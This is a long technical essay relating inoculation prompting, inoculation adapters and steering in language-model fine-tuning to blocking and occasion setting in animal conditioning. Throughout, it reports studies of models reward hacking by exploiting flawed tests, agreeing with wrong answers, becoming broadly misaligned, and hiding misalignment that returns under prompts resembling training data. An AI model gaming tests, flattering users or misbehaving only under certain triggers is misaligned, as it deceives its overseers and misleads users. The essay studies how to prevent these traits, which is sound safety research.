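The first method was residual fitting, which dealt with misleading features such as the word "never" in the task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another. A model can often do well on this task from the second sentence alone. In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) trained a classifier on such insufficient evidence and froze it. They then trained a second classifier with the first one's output added to its own, and used only the second at test time. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) proposed nearly the same method in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. For one of their tasks, answering questions about images, the frozen model was given the type of question but not the image.

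With two possible answers, the combined logit for the correct one is

z = z_b + z_m,

where z_b comes from the frozen biased classifier and z_m from the new one. Under cross-entropy, z_m changes in proportion to the shared error. When z_m starts at 0, that error is 0.018 if z_b is 4. If the biased classifier is just as confident in the wrong answer, z_b is −4 and the error is 0.982, about 55 times as large. The new classifier therefore learns mainly from the examples that the biased one gets wrong.

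Freezing A makes blocking slightly weaker than in Kamin's design, because only X is then trained to reduce the remaining error. In the earlier example with squared error, X would end at 0.078 instead of 0.026 if A were frozen after its five A+ trials. Under cross-entropy, with A at 4, X reaches 1.03 by time 100 instead of 0.77. But freezing also prevents A from learning the features that the new classifier is supposed to learn.

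Clark and colleagues also tried having the network learn how much weight to give the frozen model on each example. The network could then learn to set this weight near zero, which would remove the block, so they added a penalty to discourage this.

Residual fitting requires a separate model that captures the bias and little else. That is feasible for a telltale word but harder for a trait such as flattery, which can affect a whole answer. Language models offer an easier option because they can often produce such a trait on request.

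### Asking for the unwanted trait

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short mathematics problems whose solutions were all written in Spanish and in capital letters. They put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every problem. When they later gave the model other requests without the instruction, it almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When they instead trained the model with an instruction to use capitals, it learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

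They repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, and tested it with two neutral prompts. One was "You are a helpful assistant," and the other added "Be concise." The table gives the share of answers that showed exactly one of the two traits.

| Instruction during training | English capitals, first prompt | English capitals, second prompt | Ordinary Spanish, first prompt | Ordinary Spanish, second prompt |
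|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speak Spanish | 35% | 75% | 4% | 0% |
| Use capitals | 0% | 0% | 100% | 96% |
| None for either trait | 1% | 2% | 3% | 0% |

The last row is low because that model usually showed both traits together. Separating them worked much better in one direction than the other, and adding two words to the test prompt more than doubled one of the figures. A single test prompt could therefore give a misleading impression of how well the method works.

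The capital letters are comparable to the stronger shock in Kamin's unblocking experiment. An instruction to speak Spanish doesn't predict them, so they still produce an error the model can learn from.

The same researchers applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model harmful in unrelated conversations. Including the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during fine-tuning greatly reduced this effect for three datasets. However, the models still showed the narrow faults, such as writing insecure code, when the instruction was removed. Tan and colleagues suggest that these faults remained because the instruction described general malice instead of the specific fault.

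One effective prompt told the model that its code often contained subtle errors. A placebo prompt with much the same wording, but no mention of errors, did not reduce misalignment. The effect therefore depended on the instruction's meaning and was not simply due to changing the prompt between training and test.

In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions that produce more of the trait before training also suppress it better. They compared several instructions in each of four tasks.

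| Training data | Unwanted trait | Correlation between eliciting and suppressing the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Code that returns the one answer a visible test expects | Cheating on tests | 0.57 |
| Restaurant reviews in which mentioning ambiance goes with a high rating | Rating reviews by whether they mention ambiance | 0.90 |
| Mathematics answers that always agree with the user | Agreeing with wrong answers | 0.57 |
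| Persuasive but toxic replies on Reddit | Harassment | 0.69 |

These correlations support the first prediction, but they include neutral and irrelevant instructions as well as requests for the trait. Part of each correlation may therefore reflect the difference between relevant and irrelevant prompts rather than a steady relation between how strongly a prompt elicits the trait and how well training with it suppresses the trait. Three instructions made the model agree with wrong answers often, yet worked poorly in training. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave."

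Instructions to praise the user did not stop the model from learning to agree with wrong answers, but they did reduce how much praise it learned to give. Blocking predicts this, because an instruction should reduce the training error only for the behavior it produces.

Blocking is a harder explanation to apply to Qwen 2, a base model with no training in following instructions. None of the instructions made it cheat on tests before fine-tuning, yet they still reduced the cheating it learned, and irrelevant instructions reduced it much less. Early in fine-tuning, the model may have learned to connect the instruction with cheating, and the instruction may then have competed with the ordinary request, which would be closer to overshadowing than to blocking.

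In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) suggest that part of the effect may instead arise because any fixed training prompt can make a learned trait depend on that prompt.

### The formula behind inoculation

Wichers and colleagues also derive a formula for how much of a trait the model should learn. Let T* be the level of the trait in the training answers and T_A the level that the instruction produces before training. They assume that training brings the model exactly to T* when the instruction is present. They then define k as the change without the instruction divided by the change with it. It follows that the trait changes on ordinary requests by

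ΔT_X = k(T* − T_A).

This has the same form as the result for the Rescorla-Wagner rule after many AX+ trials:

ΔV_X = [α_X / (α_A + α_X)] × (λ − V_A − V_X).

T* replaces λ, T_A replaces the combined prediction V_A + V_X, and k is X's share of the new learning. If trait levels add in the same way as associative strengths, the two formulas are identical. A value of k near 1 would mean the model learned almost nothing new about the instruction.

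Suppose that brevity runs from 0 to 100, the training answers score 80, and the model scores 30 on ordinary requests. If k is 1, training without an instruction raises the model's score to 80. If the training prompts include an instruction that already produces 70, training adds only 10 points, and the model ends at 40 on ordinary requests. If the instruction produces 90, training lowers brevity by 10 points, which corresponds to overexpectation in animals.

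Wichers and colleagues tested the formula by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini on answers with two added traits. Across 32 comparisons, k was consistently close to 1, but slightly lower for the largest changes. One comparison showed the reversal that the formula predicts when an instruction produces more of a trait than the training answers contain.

The same experiments supported the prediction that A suppresses the learning of every trait it produces. When the training answers were playful and brief, asking for brevity during training removed almost all of the learned brevity and left most of the playfulness. When the answers were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness also prevented the model from learning empathy. This is probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic too, so the instruction already produced both traits.

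Preliminary experiments suggested that inoculation became less effective with longer training in two of the four main tasks. This is expected if blocking fades under cross-entropy, as it does in the earlier calculations. Wichers and colleagues suggest another cause, that fine-tuning overrides the model's original understanding of the instruction.

### Teaching the model what the cue means

With an ordinary instruction, the experimenter doesn't control the A+ phase, because the model learned what "Spanish" means long before. Tan and colleagues came closer to Kamin's design by creating a new association. In the first phase, they trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German after "You are Alice" and in Spanish after "You are Bob." In the second, they trained it on German answers with "You are Alice" before each problem. Afterward, the model still answered in Spanish as Bob, as it did when the second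 phase used an explicit instruction to speak German. When the second phase used "You are a helpful assistant" instead, the model learned to answer in German even as Bob.

The researchers also ran the second phase without the first. The Alice prompt then failed to stop the model from speaking German as Bob. This resembles Kamin's comparison between rats with and without earlier noise training, but the model had also never learned that Bob speaks Spanish, which might be why it used German. A better control would keep the whole first phase and then train on German answers under a new name, such as Carol.

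In another version, Alice stood for capitals and Bob for Spanish. The Bob prompt worked about as well as a direct request for Spanish, but the Alice prompt was weaker than a direct request for capitals. An association can therefore affect the model's answers and still provide only partial protection.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, varied the earlier learning more cleanly. They added a new token, or unit of text, to a model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent it, using about a thousand pairs of answers, one with the unwanted trait and one without. The token then served as the instruction during fine-tuning. In a control condition, the new token was a copy of the token for "thing" and did not get this training. They also compared an English instruction with and without extra training on the same pairs.

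The table gives the average danger score, from 0 to 1, of advice on extreme sports and finance when the instruction was absent. It covers three models with 27 to 32 billion weights.

| Instruction during fine-tuning | No earlier training on the pairs | Earlier training on the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.126 | 0.123 |
| New token | 0.152 | 0.129 |

As blocking predicts, the new token benefited from earlier training, while the English instruction, which the models already understood, hardly did. The benefit was small, however, and the results of separate runs overlapped in three of the six combinations of model and topic. The fine-tuning data also included many clean examples without the instruction (AX+ mixed with X−, in conditioning notation), so the models could learn directly not to give dangerous advice when the instruction was absent. Therefore, only the difference between the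 trained and untrained tokens can count as evidence of blocking.

The method did not work for every trait. The trained token reduced Qwen's score for gaming an evaluation from 78.4 to 15.4 out of 100, slightly better than an English instruction did. But it reduced the rate of agreeing with wrong answers only from 29.8% to 27.4%, while an English instruction with clean examples reduced it to 17.7%.

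### Adapters that carry the trait

Inoculation adapters match Kamin's three stages most closely. An adapter here is a set of added LoRA weights that researchers can attach to a model or remove. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, used the following procedure:

1. A+: Train an adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
2. AX+: Freeze this adapter, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on data that show both the wanted and the unwanted trait.
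3. X?: Remove the first adapter and test the model with only the second.

In one experiment, the training data were reckless answers about extreme sports, translated into French. The aim was to teach the model to speak French without causing emergent misalignment. The first adapter was trained on 5,000 ordinary conversations that another model had rewritten to be blatantly misaligned. The resulting model learned French about as well as one trained with an inoculation prompt and was less misaligned.

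Both adapters receive the same text, so X is no longer a separate stimulus. The adapters compete because their effects combine in the same output. In the closest parallel from earlier network experiments, by Kleinman and colleagues, one pathway learned little because another already produced the right output.

Riché and colleagues ran two controls for the first phase. A frozen adapter with random weights of the same overall size made almost no difference. A frozen adapter trained on an unrelated trait reduced the unwanted trait somewhat, but significantly less than the relevant adapter did. The unrelated adapter also reduced the wanted trait, so some of its effect may come from making both traits depend on the adapter's presence. The relevant adapter lowered the loss at the start of the second phase, as blocking requires.

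An adapter can supply a trait even when the model can't produce it on request. In the clearest demonstration, Riché and colleagues trained a model on French answers written in a cipher. The cipher moved the first letter of each word seven places forward in the alphabet, the second eight, and so on, which turns "oui" into "vcr." They wanted the model to learn French but not the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed because the model could not write in this cipher when asked, so a prompt could not supply it during training. When they instead used an adapter that had already learned the cipher, the model learned to speak French without reliably learning to encode its answers, even though every French word it saw during this training was encoded.

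Two other experiments used traits that prompts elicited poorly: hate speech, which a safety-trained model refused to write, and flattery, in a base model that followed instructions unreliably. Adapters suppressed hate speech well and flattery partly, while prompting was among the weakest methods.

The base-model experiment needed an extra first step, in which Riché and colleagues trained a temporary adapter to follow instructions so that the inoculation adapter would learn only flattery. Otherwise the inoculation adapter would have learned instruction-following too, and could have blocked both.

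Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a simpler way to supply a trait directly inside the model. Researchers find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the trait, then push the activity along it during fine-tuning:

h ← h + cv,

where h is the activity, v the direction and c the strength of the push, which Riché and colleagues set at 5. They remove the push afterwards. It is the same for every input, whereas the effect of an adapter depends on the text.

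Riché and colleagues compared the methods in nine experiments, on models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion weights. On average, plain inoculation adapters suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but preserved less of the wanted trait than prompting or preventative steering did. A second version learned to weaken the frozen adapter depending on the input, much like the adjustable weighting in residual fitting. It preserved about as much of the wanted trait as steering did and suppressed the unwanted one more. A third version also adjusted the new adapter. It preserved about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary fine-tuning did and suppressed the unwanted trait about as well as steering.

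The confidence intervals for these averages are too wide to establish how much better adapters are. The intervals for single experiments on emergent misalignment may themselves be too narrow, because they treat 480 answers to 48 questions as independent. On the other hand, Riché and colleagues often gave prompting and steering an advantage by reporting only the best of several variants. When Africa and Holmes tried a plain inoculation adapter on sports advice, it erased the wanted trait of including historical background.

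Adapters also help explain why inoculation works. A model might infer from an instruction that its training data are unusual and shouldn't guide its behavior elsewhere. An adapter supplies the trait without that message, so its success suggests that supplying the trait can be enough. The message in a prompt may still add some benefit.

### Explaining away a reward

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe prompting and steering as ways to "explain away" a trait. They start from a common form of training in which a model earns a reward r for its answers and pays a penalty for moving away from its original output probabilities. If π₀(y | x) is the original probability of answer y to prompt x, the best possible new probabilities are

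π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β),

where β sets the size of the penalty.

Now suppose that the reward combines several independent properties of the answer, such as helpfulness and flattery. If c_i measures how strongly an answer shows property i, taking logarithms gives

log π*(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + (1/β) Σ log c_i(x, y) + K(x),

where K is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Training has to supply the sum. But if an instruction A already makes answers with the unwanted property u more likely, it supplies part of that sum in advance:

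log π₀(y | x, A) − log π₀(y | x) ≈ γ log c_u(x, y).

Subtracting this from the target leaves (1/β − γ) log c_u for the model to learn. Nothing remains if γ equals 1/β. A larger γ makes the model learn to avoid the property, and a negative γ makes it learn the property more strongly.

The shared error in the Rescorla-Wagner rule involves the same subtraction, but the rule describes each step of learning, whereas this derivation compares only the start with the best possible end. The derivation also requires the target to stay fixed when the instruction is added. In supervised fine-tuning, the training answers fix the target. With a reward, whether it stays fixed depends on how researchers calculate the penalty. If the penalty measures distance from the original model given the same instruction, the best probabilities become π₀(y | x, A) exp(r / β), up to a constant factor. The instruction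 then moves the target as well as the starting point, so the model still has to learn the full effect of the reward.

Bhalla and colleagues tested the idea on an 8-billion-parameter model. In two stages of its training, they rewrote 5% of the examples so that the answers showed one of five traits, including cheerfulness and overconfidence. Inoculation prompting, steering, and subtracting a score for the trait from the reward all substantially reduced how much of the trait the model learned. Removing the affected tokens was less reliable for traits spread throughout an answer. Only prompting and steering resemble blocking. Subtracting from the reward is more like giving the rat a weaker shock, and removing tokens is more like skipping trials.

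### When the model produces its own training data

In reinforcement learning, an instruction can increase the number of trials from which a model learns the unwanted behavior. If a model cheats with probability p and earns a reward of 1 for cheating and 0 otherwise, the average gradient for the logit of cheating is p(1 − p) in the simplest form of reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning on examples of cheating, it is 1 − p.

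| Probability of cheating before the update | Supervised gradient | Reinforcement gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

An instruction that raises the rate of cheating from 1% to 50% roughly halves the supervised gradient but makes the reinforcement gradient 25 times larger. A can help the model learn about X by changing what the model does, just as the landmark helped rats learn by leading them to the correct corner. Riché and colleagues list this effect on exploration among the known drawbacks of inoculation prompting.

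Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that prompts reduced emergent misalignment in reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so the model could pass only by exploiting the tests' flaws (reward hacking). Models that learned to reward hack became more misaligned in other settings, but those that learned it under an instruction describing it as acceptable were about as misaligned as models that never learned it.

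Blocking is a less direct analogy here, because the instruction doesn't ask for general misalignment. The analogy holds only if reward hacking is the outcome and both the instruction and a generally malicious disposition can produce it. The instruction would then reduce the error that could otherwise strengthen the disposition.

Jose and Stastny also tried to provide the protection before reinforcement learning. They trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behavior, then ran the same reinforcement learning without the instruction. The model expressed the intended belief, even when challenged, but became more misaligned than reward hackers trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Earlier learning about A blocks X only if A is present in the compound phase, so blocking can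 explain why the documents didn't help, but not why they increased misalignment. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between reward hacking and misalignment instead of replacing it.

Other evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that inoculation prompts reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, but Jose and Stastny cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models exploited a loophole almost every time when the prompt included a particular instruction, and almost never after it was removed. This difference alone doesn't establish whether the instruction blocked learning or became a condition for the behavior.

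### Framing the data as worse than they are

If an instruction that asks for a trait weakens learning of that trait, an instruction that forbids it should strengthen learning, as long as the training answers still show the trait. Researchers call this negative inoculation. It is the counterpart of superconditioning, in which a cue that predicts no outcome makes the outcome more surprising.

Under cross-entropy, the effect may be very small at first. Suppose a model shows a trait 1% of the time (a logit of −4.6). The error on an example with the trait is already 0.99, so a warning can hardly increase it. A warning that lowers the logit by another 4 matters later, because the logit has further to rise before the error shrinks. The table treats the ordinary request and the instruction as two equally strong cues, both of which can change.

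| Training time | Trait without the instruction, after training with a neutral one | Trait without the instruction, after training with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 26% | 69% |

Wichers and colleagues found two cases that fit the prediction when they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini. In both, the instruction lowered a trait in the original model, and training with the instruction then increased that trait more than training without it. Bhalla and colleagues likewise argue that steering a model away from a wanted trait during training should make it learn the trait more strongly.

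In reinforcement learning, MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model not to exploit flaws in its tests. The model learned to exploit them later in training than it would have without the instruction, but then became more misaligned. The delay fits the formula for the reinforcement gradient, since the warning makes successful exploits rarer at first, and the stronger misalignment fits superconditioning.

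Supervised fine-tuning on realistic examples of reward hacking has not reproduced this result. Similar warnings did not make open-weight models measurably more misaligned than training without a warning, even with longer training, so too little training is probably not the reason. A warning that only dangerously misaligned systems would behave this way seemed to reduce misalignment slightly. The model may have found such an extreme statement implausible, in which case the warning would not have worked as a cue against the behavior. Positive inoculation was also difficult with these data. A simple request to exploit the tests had little effect, and the only prompt that prevented misalignment closely followed the one used to generate the examples.

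One result from Tan and colleagues contradicts the prediction, at least if the instruction is taken literally. They had a model that was told to love owls generate lists of numbers, then fine-tuned another copy of the model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal in about 25% of answers, up from 10% before training. Adding "You hate owls" during this training should have strengthened the preference, but it prevented the increase, much as "You love owls" did. An instruction to love birds did not prevent it. Tan and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to give more weight to the word "owl," which both effective instructions contained. To predict whether an instruction will block a trait or strengthen it, a researcher therefore has to measure how the instruction changes the probability of the training answers.

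## When the extra cue becomes a condition

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on Spanish answers under an instruction to write Spanish, and the model answers in English once the instruction is gone. The model may have learned little about using Spanish for ordinary requests, which would be blocking. Or it may have learned to write Spanish when the instruction, or something like it, is present, which Riché and Warncke call conditionalization. By their definition, a model has conditionalized a trait to a pattern if, after fine-tuning, it shows the trait substantially more with that pattern than with a varied set of prompts that lack it. The pattern can be unrelated to the trait, such as a fixed sentence about Venus or the markers that delimit a system prompt (the instructions placed before a user's request).

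### Occasion setting and renewal

Conditionalization resembles two effects in animals. One is occasion setting, in which one cue signals whether another cue predicts the outcome. In a standard experiment, food follows X alone but not X with A, and the animal learns to respond to X only when A is absent. *SSCC TD*, a simulation study of conditioning, describes Holland's finding that what A becomes depends on timing. When A and X appear together, A becomes an ordinary inhibitor, a cue with negative strength. When A comes before X, A does not seem to become an inhibitor, but it still controls the response to X.

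An ordinary cue adds its strength to the total, so the response to A and X is V_A + V_X. An occasion setter acts more like a gate:

response = g V_X,

where g depends on whether A has appeared. The version closest to conditionalization is the one in which the outcome follows X only after A, so that g is 1 after A and 0 otherwise. Learning such a task doesn't prove that the animal uses a gate. As *Loss of Hierarchical Control by Occasion Setters* points out, it might have linked A directly to the outcome.

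Renewal is the return of an extinguished response when the surroundings change. The simplest design in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* has three phases. Rats first learn to fear a cue in one box. Researchers then present the cue without shock in another box that looks and smells different. When the rats return to the first box, they fear the cue again. Control rats spend all three phases in the same box.

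The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts some renewal if the second box counts as a cue. Suppose the feared cue starts with a strength of 1, the box starts at 0, and they are equally salient. Extinction brings their sum to 0, leaving the cue at 0.5 and the box at −0.5. Outside that box, half of the fear returns. *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* mentions two other explanations. The second box may be an occasion setter, or the first box may have gained strength of its own, which adds to the cue's remaining strength. The last explanation does not easily account for the finding that renewal still occurs after extinction of the first box.

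### What each account predicts

An instruction can block only the traits it elicits, so an irrelevant sentence can't block any. But if the sentence accompanies every training example, the model may come to rely on it, either because it overshadows the request or because it acts as a gate. Every trait in the data should then weaken when the sentence is absent.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule gives more exact predictions. Suppose the training answers always show one wanted and one unwanted trait, each with λ = 1. The request and the prompts are equally salient, and every eliciting instruction starts with a strength of 0.9 for the unwanted trait. All other strengths start at 0. The table gives the strength of the request alone for each trait after long training.

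| Prompts during training | Unwanted trait | Wanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One irrelevant sentence | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 irrelevant sentences | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One eliciting instruction | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 eliciting instructions | 0.10 | 1.00 |

With N equally common prompts, the request receives N/(N + 1) of the new learning, because it appears in every example while each prompt appears in only one of every N. A single eliciting instruction therefore blocks learning of the unwanted trait but also overshadows learning of the wanted one. Varying the instruction's wording should remove the overshadowing and leave most of the blocking. In practice it may reduce overshadowing less than this, because the rephrasings share a meaning that the model could treat as a single cue.

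In every row with a prompt, restoring a training prompt at test brings both traits back to 1. A gate would produce the same result, so a trait returning with its training prompt is not evidence against blocking.

### Fixed, irrelevant and rephrased prompts

Riché and Warncke adapted seven experiments from Tan and colleagues and from Wichers and colleagues. They trained models with a fixed inoculation prompt, with many rephrasings of it, or with an irrelevant prompt, such as a fact about Venus or the persona of a perfume designer. They confirmed that the irrelevant prompts did not elicit the traits before training. The table shows how they graded the evidence.

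| Training data | Irrelevant prompts weaken some traits | Inoculation prompt also weakens the wanted trait | Rephrasing restores the wanted trait, sometimes with the unwanted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish in capitals | No | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
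| Reward hacking | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Code written to pass a visible test | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Persuasive but toxic replies | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

The pairs of styles fit the predictions best. When the training answers were French and playful, a fixed request for playfulness suppressed both traits. Using thousands of rephrasings of the request instead restored most of the French but only slightly increased the playfulness. The strong effect on French, the wanted trait, is hard to reconcile with Wichers and colleagues' experiments on similar pairs, where the model seemed to learn almost nothing new about the instruction (k was close to 1). The models and training settings differed, and k may depend on them.

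When the two traits were Spanish and capital letters, irrelevant prompts did not suppress either one. They made both traits carry over better to new kinds of request, which would not be expected if the prompts had overshadowed the traits or become a condition for them.

Blocking explains the emergent misalignment experiments least well. Rephrasing the prompts removed most or all of the protection, although they were still requests for the unwanted behavior. Blocking can explain this only if the rephrased prompts elicited that behavior less well. With insecure code, a prompt describing general malice did not work, while a direct request for insecure code did. Riché and Warncke regard such a request as a confound, because it already elicits everything the model would learn from the data and so leaves little to learn. In terms of prediction error, this is still blocking, but it blocks learning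 of the wanted behavior as well as the unwanted behavior.

Some of the apparent protection required no special prompt. Training with the model's default system prompt and testing with another neutral one also reduced misalignment, and generalization decrement could explain this. The tests may also have made irrelevant prompts look more selective than they were. In the medical experiment, the researchers measured the narrow behavior on the training examples but misalignment on unrelated questions, where any dependence on the training context would have a larger effect.

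Other results suggest a smaller role for conditionalization. Neither Tan and colleagues' placebo prompt nor a nonsense string reduced the misalignment that GPT-4.1 learned from insecure code. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that strong eliciting prompts lowered misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from about 7% to 0.3% or less, and did better than placebos. Some protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present at test, which would not be expected if the models had simply learned to misbehave only when they saw the prompt. Tan and colleagues also found that asking GPT-4.1 for Spanish during training made it learn to write in capitals less well, as would be expected if the instruction overshadowed the capitals.

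Riché and Warncke list several limits of their evidence. Each point in their plots comes from a single training run, the models were fairly weak, the traits were often correlated, and their misalignment test differed from the original. They do not think conditionalization explains all of inoculation's effect, and they could not determine how much it explains, which seemed to vary greatly between experiments. They believe a successful inoculation prompt mainly affects the unwanted trait.

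They also suggest that the two processes might combine if the model quickly ties the unwanted trait to the instruction early in training, which removes the need to learn a general version. This could also explain how prompts that don't elicit a trait before training, like those given to Qwen 2, can still suppress it. Riché and colleagues report that their inoculation prompts for emergent misalignment also often failed to elicit either the narrow fault or the broader misalignment before training, perhaps because the model refused.

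### Traits that return

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examined three ways of preventing emergent misalignment: mixing in harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. All three could make models look safe on standard questions but leave them misaligned when the prompt resembled the training data.

In one mixture, 90% of the examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary conversations. After fine-tuning on it, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but to 25% when a system prompt specified a code-like format. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts this kind of split, because if the outcome follows cues A and X together but not X alone, A's associative strength ends at 1 and X's at 0.

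Training on harmless data afterwards resembles the renewal experiment, because the model learns the fault while writing code, unlearns it in conversation, and is then tested in a code-like setting. After 10,000 harmless examples, GPT-4o was misaligned in 0.41% of answers with the code-like prompt, about ten times the rate without it. That rate is small, but the original model's was 0%. To match the rats that stayed in one box, a model would need to receive the harmless training in the code-like format too.

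In the inoculation experiments, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under an instruction to be malicious. Harmless system prompts, including some with instructions to be honest, later triggered misaligned behavior. The same prompts did not do so in two controls, the original model and a model trained on secure code. Training on insecure code had therefore given these prompts a new effect. Blocking alone does not predict this, because in the worked example a blocked model learns almost nothing about either the instruction or the request.

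Even prompts with the opposite meaning could bring a trait back. In one experiment, the data taught the model to adopt Hitler's persona when a question came with a certain formatting instruction. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler in 31% of tests. Inoculated models almost never did so without a system prompt, but they nearly always did with the inoculation prompt, and often did with a prompt forbidding the behavior that the inoculation prompt called for. The results varied widely between training runs. One loosely similar prompt produced the persona in 0% of answers from some models and 90% from others. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only when the wording was very similar.

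If similarity depends on how the model represents a prompt, it is easier to see why an opposite instruction should work. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of inoculated Qwen models just before they answered. They compared the activity under many test prompts with its average over the inoculated training examples.

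| Trait and model | Rank correlation with internal similarity | Rank correlation with similarity of text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion weights | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion weights | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals, 7 billion weights | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals, 14 billion weights | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The closer the activity was to the training average, the more strongly the trait returned. These are correlations, so the similarity may not have caused the return. A prompt that directly requests capitals could also produce similar activity because the model is about to write in capitals.

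Another result from Dubiński and colleagues connects conditional misalignment to prediction error. They had GPT-4.1 produce false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then fine-tuned it on those answers with the same prompt. Because the model had written the answers itself, its prediction error on them should have been small. When the prompt was restored, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. In further tests on two other models, conditional misalignment rose as the training answers became less probable to the model. This would be expected if the prompt gains strength only from the error that remains when it is present. However, training Qwen3-32B on its own answers did not substantially reduce its conditional misalignment.

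### Inoculating part of the data

If some dependence on the prompt is unavoidable, a developer can try to confine it to the unwanted trait. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a developer can identify a few clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. Its method, stratified inoculation prompting, gives these examples various prompts that don't request the unwanted trait and gives all other examples the inoculation prompt. The clean examples were 5% of the data, and the researchers repeated them until they made up 25% of training.

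Across six pairs of traits, with three training runs for each, models trained this way kept more of the wanted trait on average than ordinary inoculated models and showed less of the unwanted trait under unrelated prompts. A control trained on the same examples, repeated equally often but always under the inoculation prompt, did less well, so repetition alone does not explain the gain.

For the unwanted trait, this is AX+ training mixed with X−, as in Africa and Holmes's experiments. For the wanted trait, the outcome follows X with or without A. The method therefore works by teaching a discrimination, and its success is not evidence of blocking. Mistakes in sorting the data had the expected effects. Putting examples with the unwanted trait among the clean ones made the trait appear much more under ordinary prompts. Putting clean answers under the inoculation prompt did little harm, and it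 weakened the unwanted trait when the prompt was used again, roughly in proportion to the share of clean answers.

### Inoculation with a learned token

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) gave the prompt its meaning in an earlier phase, as Kamin did with the noise. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on documents in which AI systems behaved badly in a special mode named by a new token and normally outside it. They then gave the model general conversational training, fine-tuned it on risky advice under system prompts containing the token, and tested it without the token.

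| Model | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Same fine-tuning prompts, no earlier documents | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Earlier documents about unsafe behavior | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The first row is a control with irrelevant prompts, which did not reduce misalignment compared with using no prompts. Making the behavior conditional on an unfamiliar tag was therefore not enough here. The control is slightly imperfect because it spelled the tag with several existing tokens instead of one new one. Documents that tied the token to harmless habits, such as relating every question to baking, also reduced misalignment, by 9 points for risky advice and 13 for the broader tests on average. Part of the benefit therefore came from learning that the token marks a special context, regardless of what happens in it.

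Even without the token, telling the fine-tuned model that it was in "quarantine mode" raised its risky-advice score from 0.21 to 0.51. Before fine-tuning on risky advice, the same words had no effect. The method did not outperform ordinary inoculation prompting, and it was ineffective in a smaller model and only partly effective in a larger one.

In one of O'Brien and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, formatting instructions accidentally became a condition for misalignment. Every training request combined a question with formatting instructions, and the model earned rewards for both dangerous advice and correct formatting. Models trained with the learned token later became more misaligned when a test question included formatting instructions, while models trained with an ordinary inoculation prompt barely changed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the inoculation prompt was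 already associated with misalignment, so the format acquired less of that association. If so, competition from the prompt kept the formatting instructions from becoming a strong condition.

### Comparisons that would separate the accounts

Testing only with and without the training prompt can't distinguish blocking, overshadowing and gating. The comparisons below would do more.

| Measurement | Blocking | Overshadowing | Gate |
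|---|---|---|---|
| Error on the unwanted trait at the first training step | Small | Normal | Normal |
| Wanted trait when the prompt is absent | Kept | Weakened | Weakened if the gate covers it |
| Unwanted trait with the prompt, compared with the original model under the same prompt | Little change | Increases | Increases |
| Unwanted trait with the prompt, after training the prompt on other requests without the trait | Decreases | Decreases | Remains |

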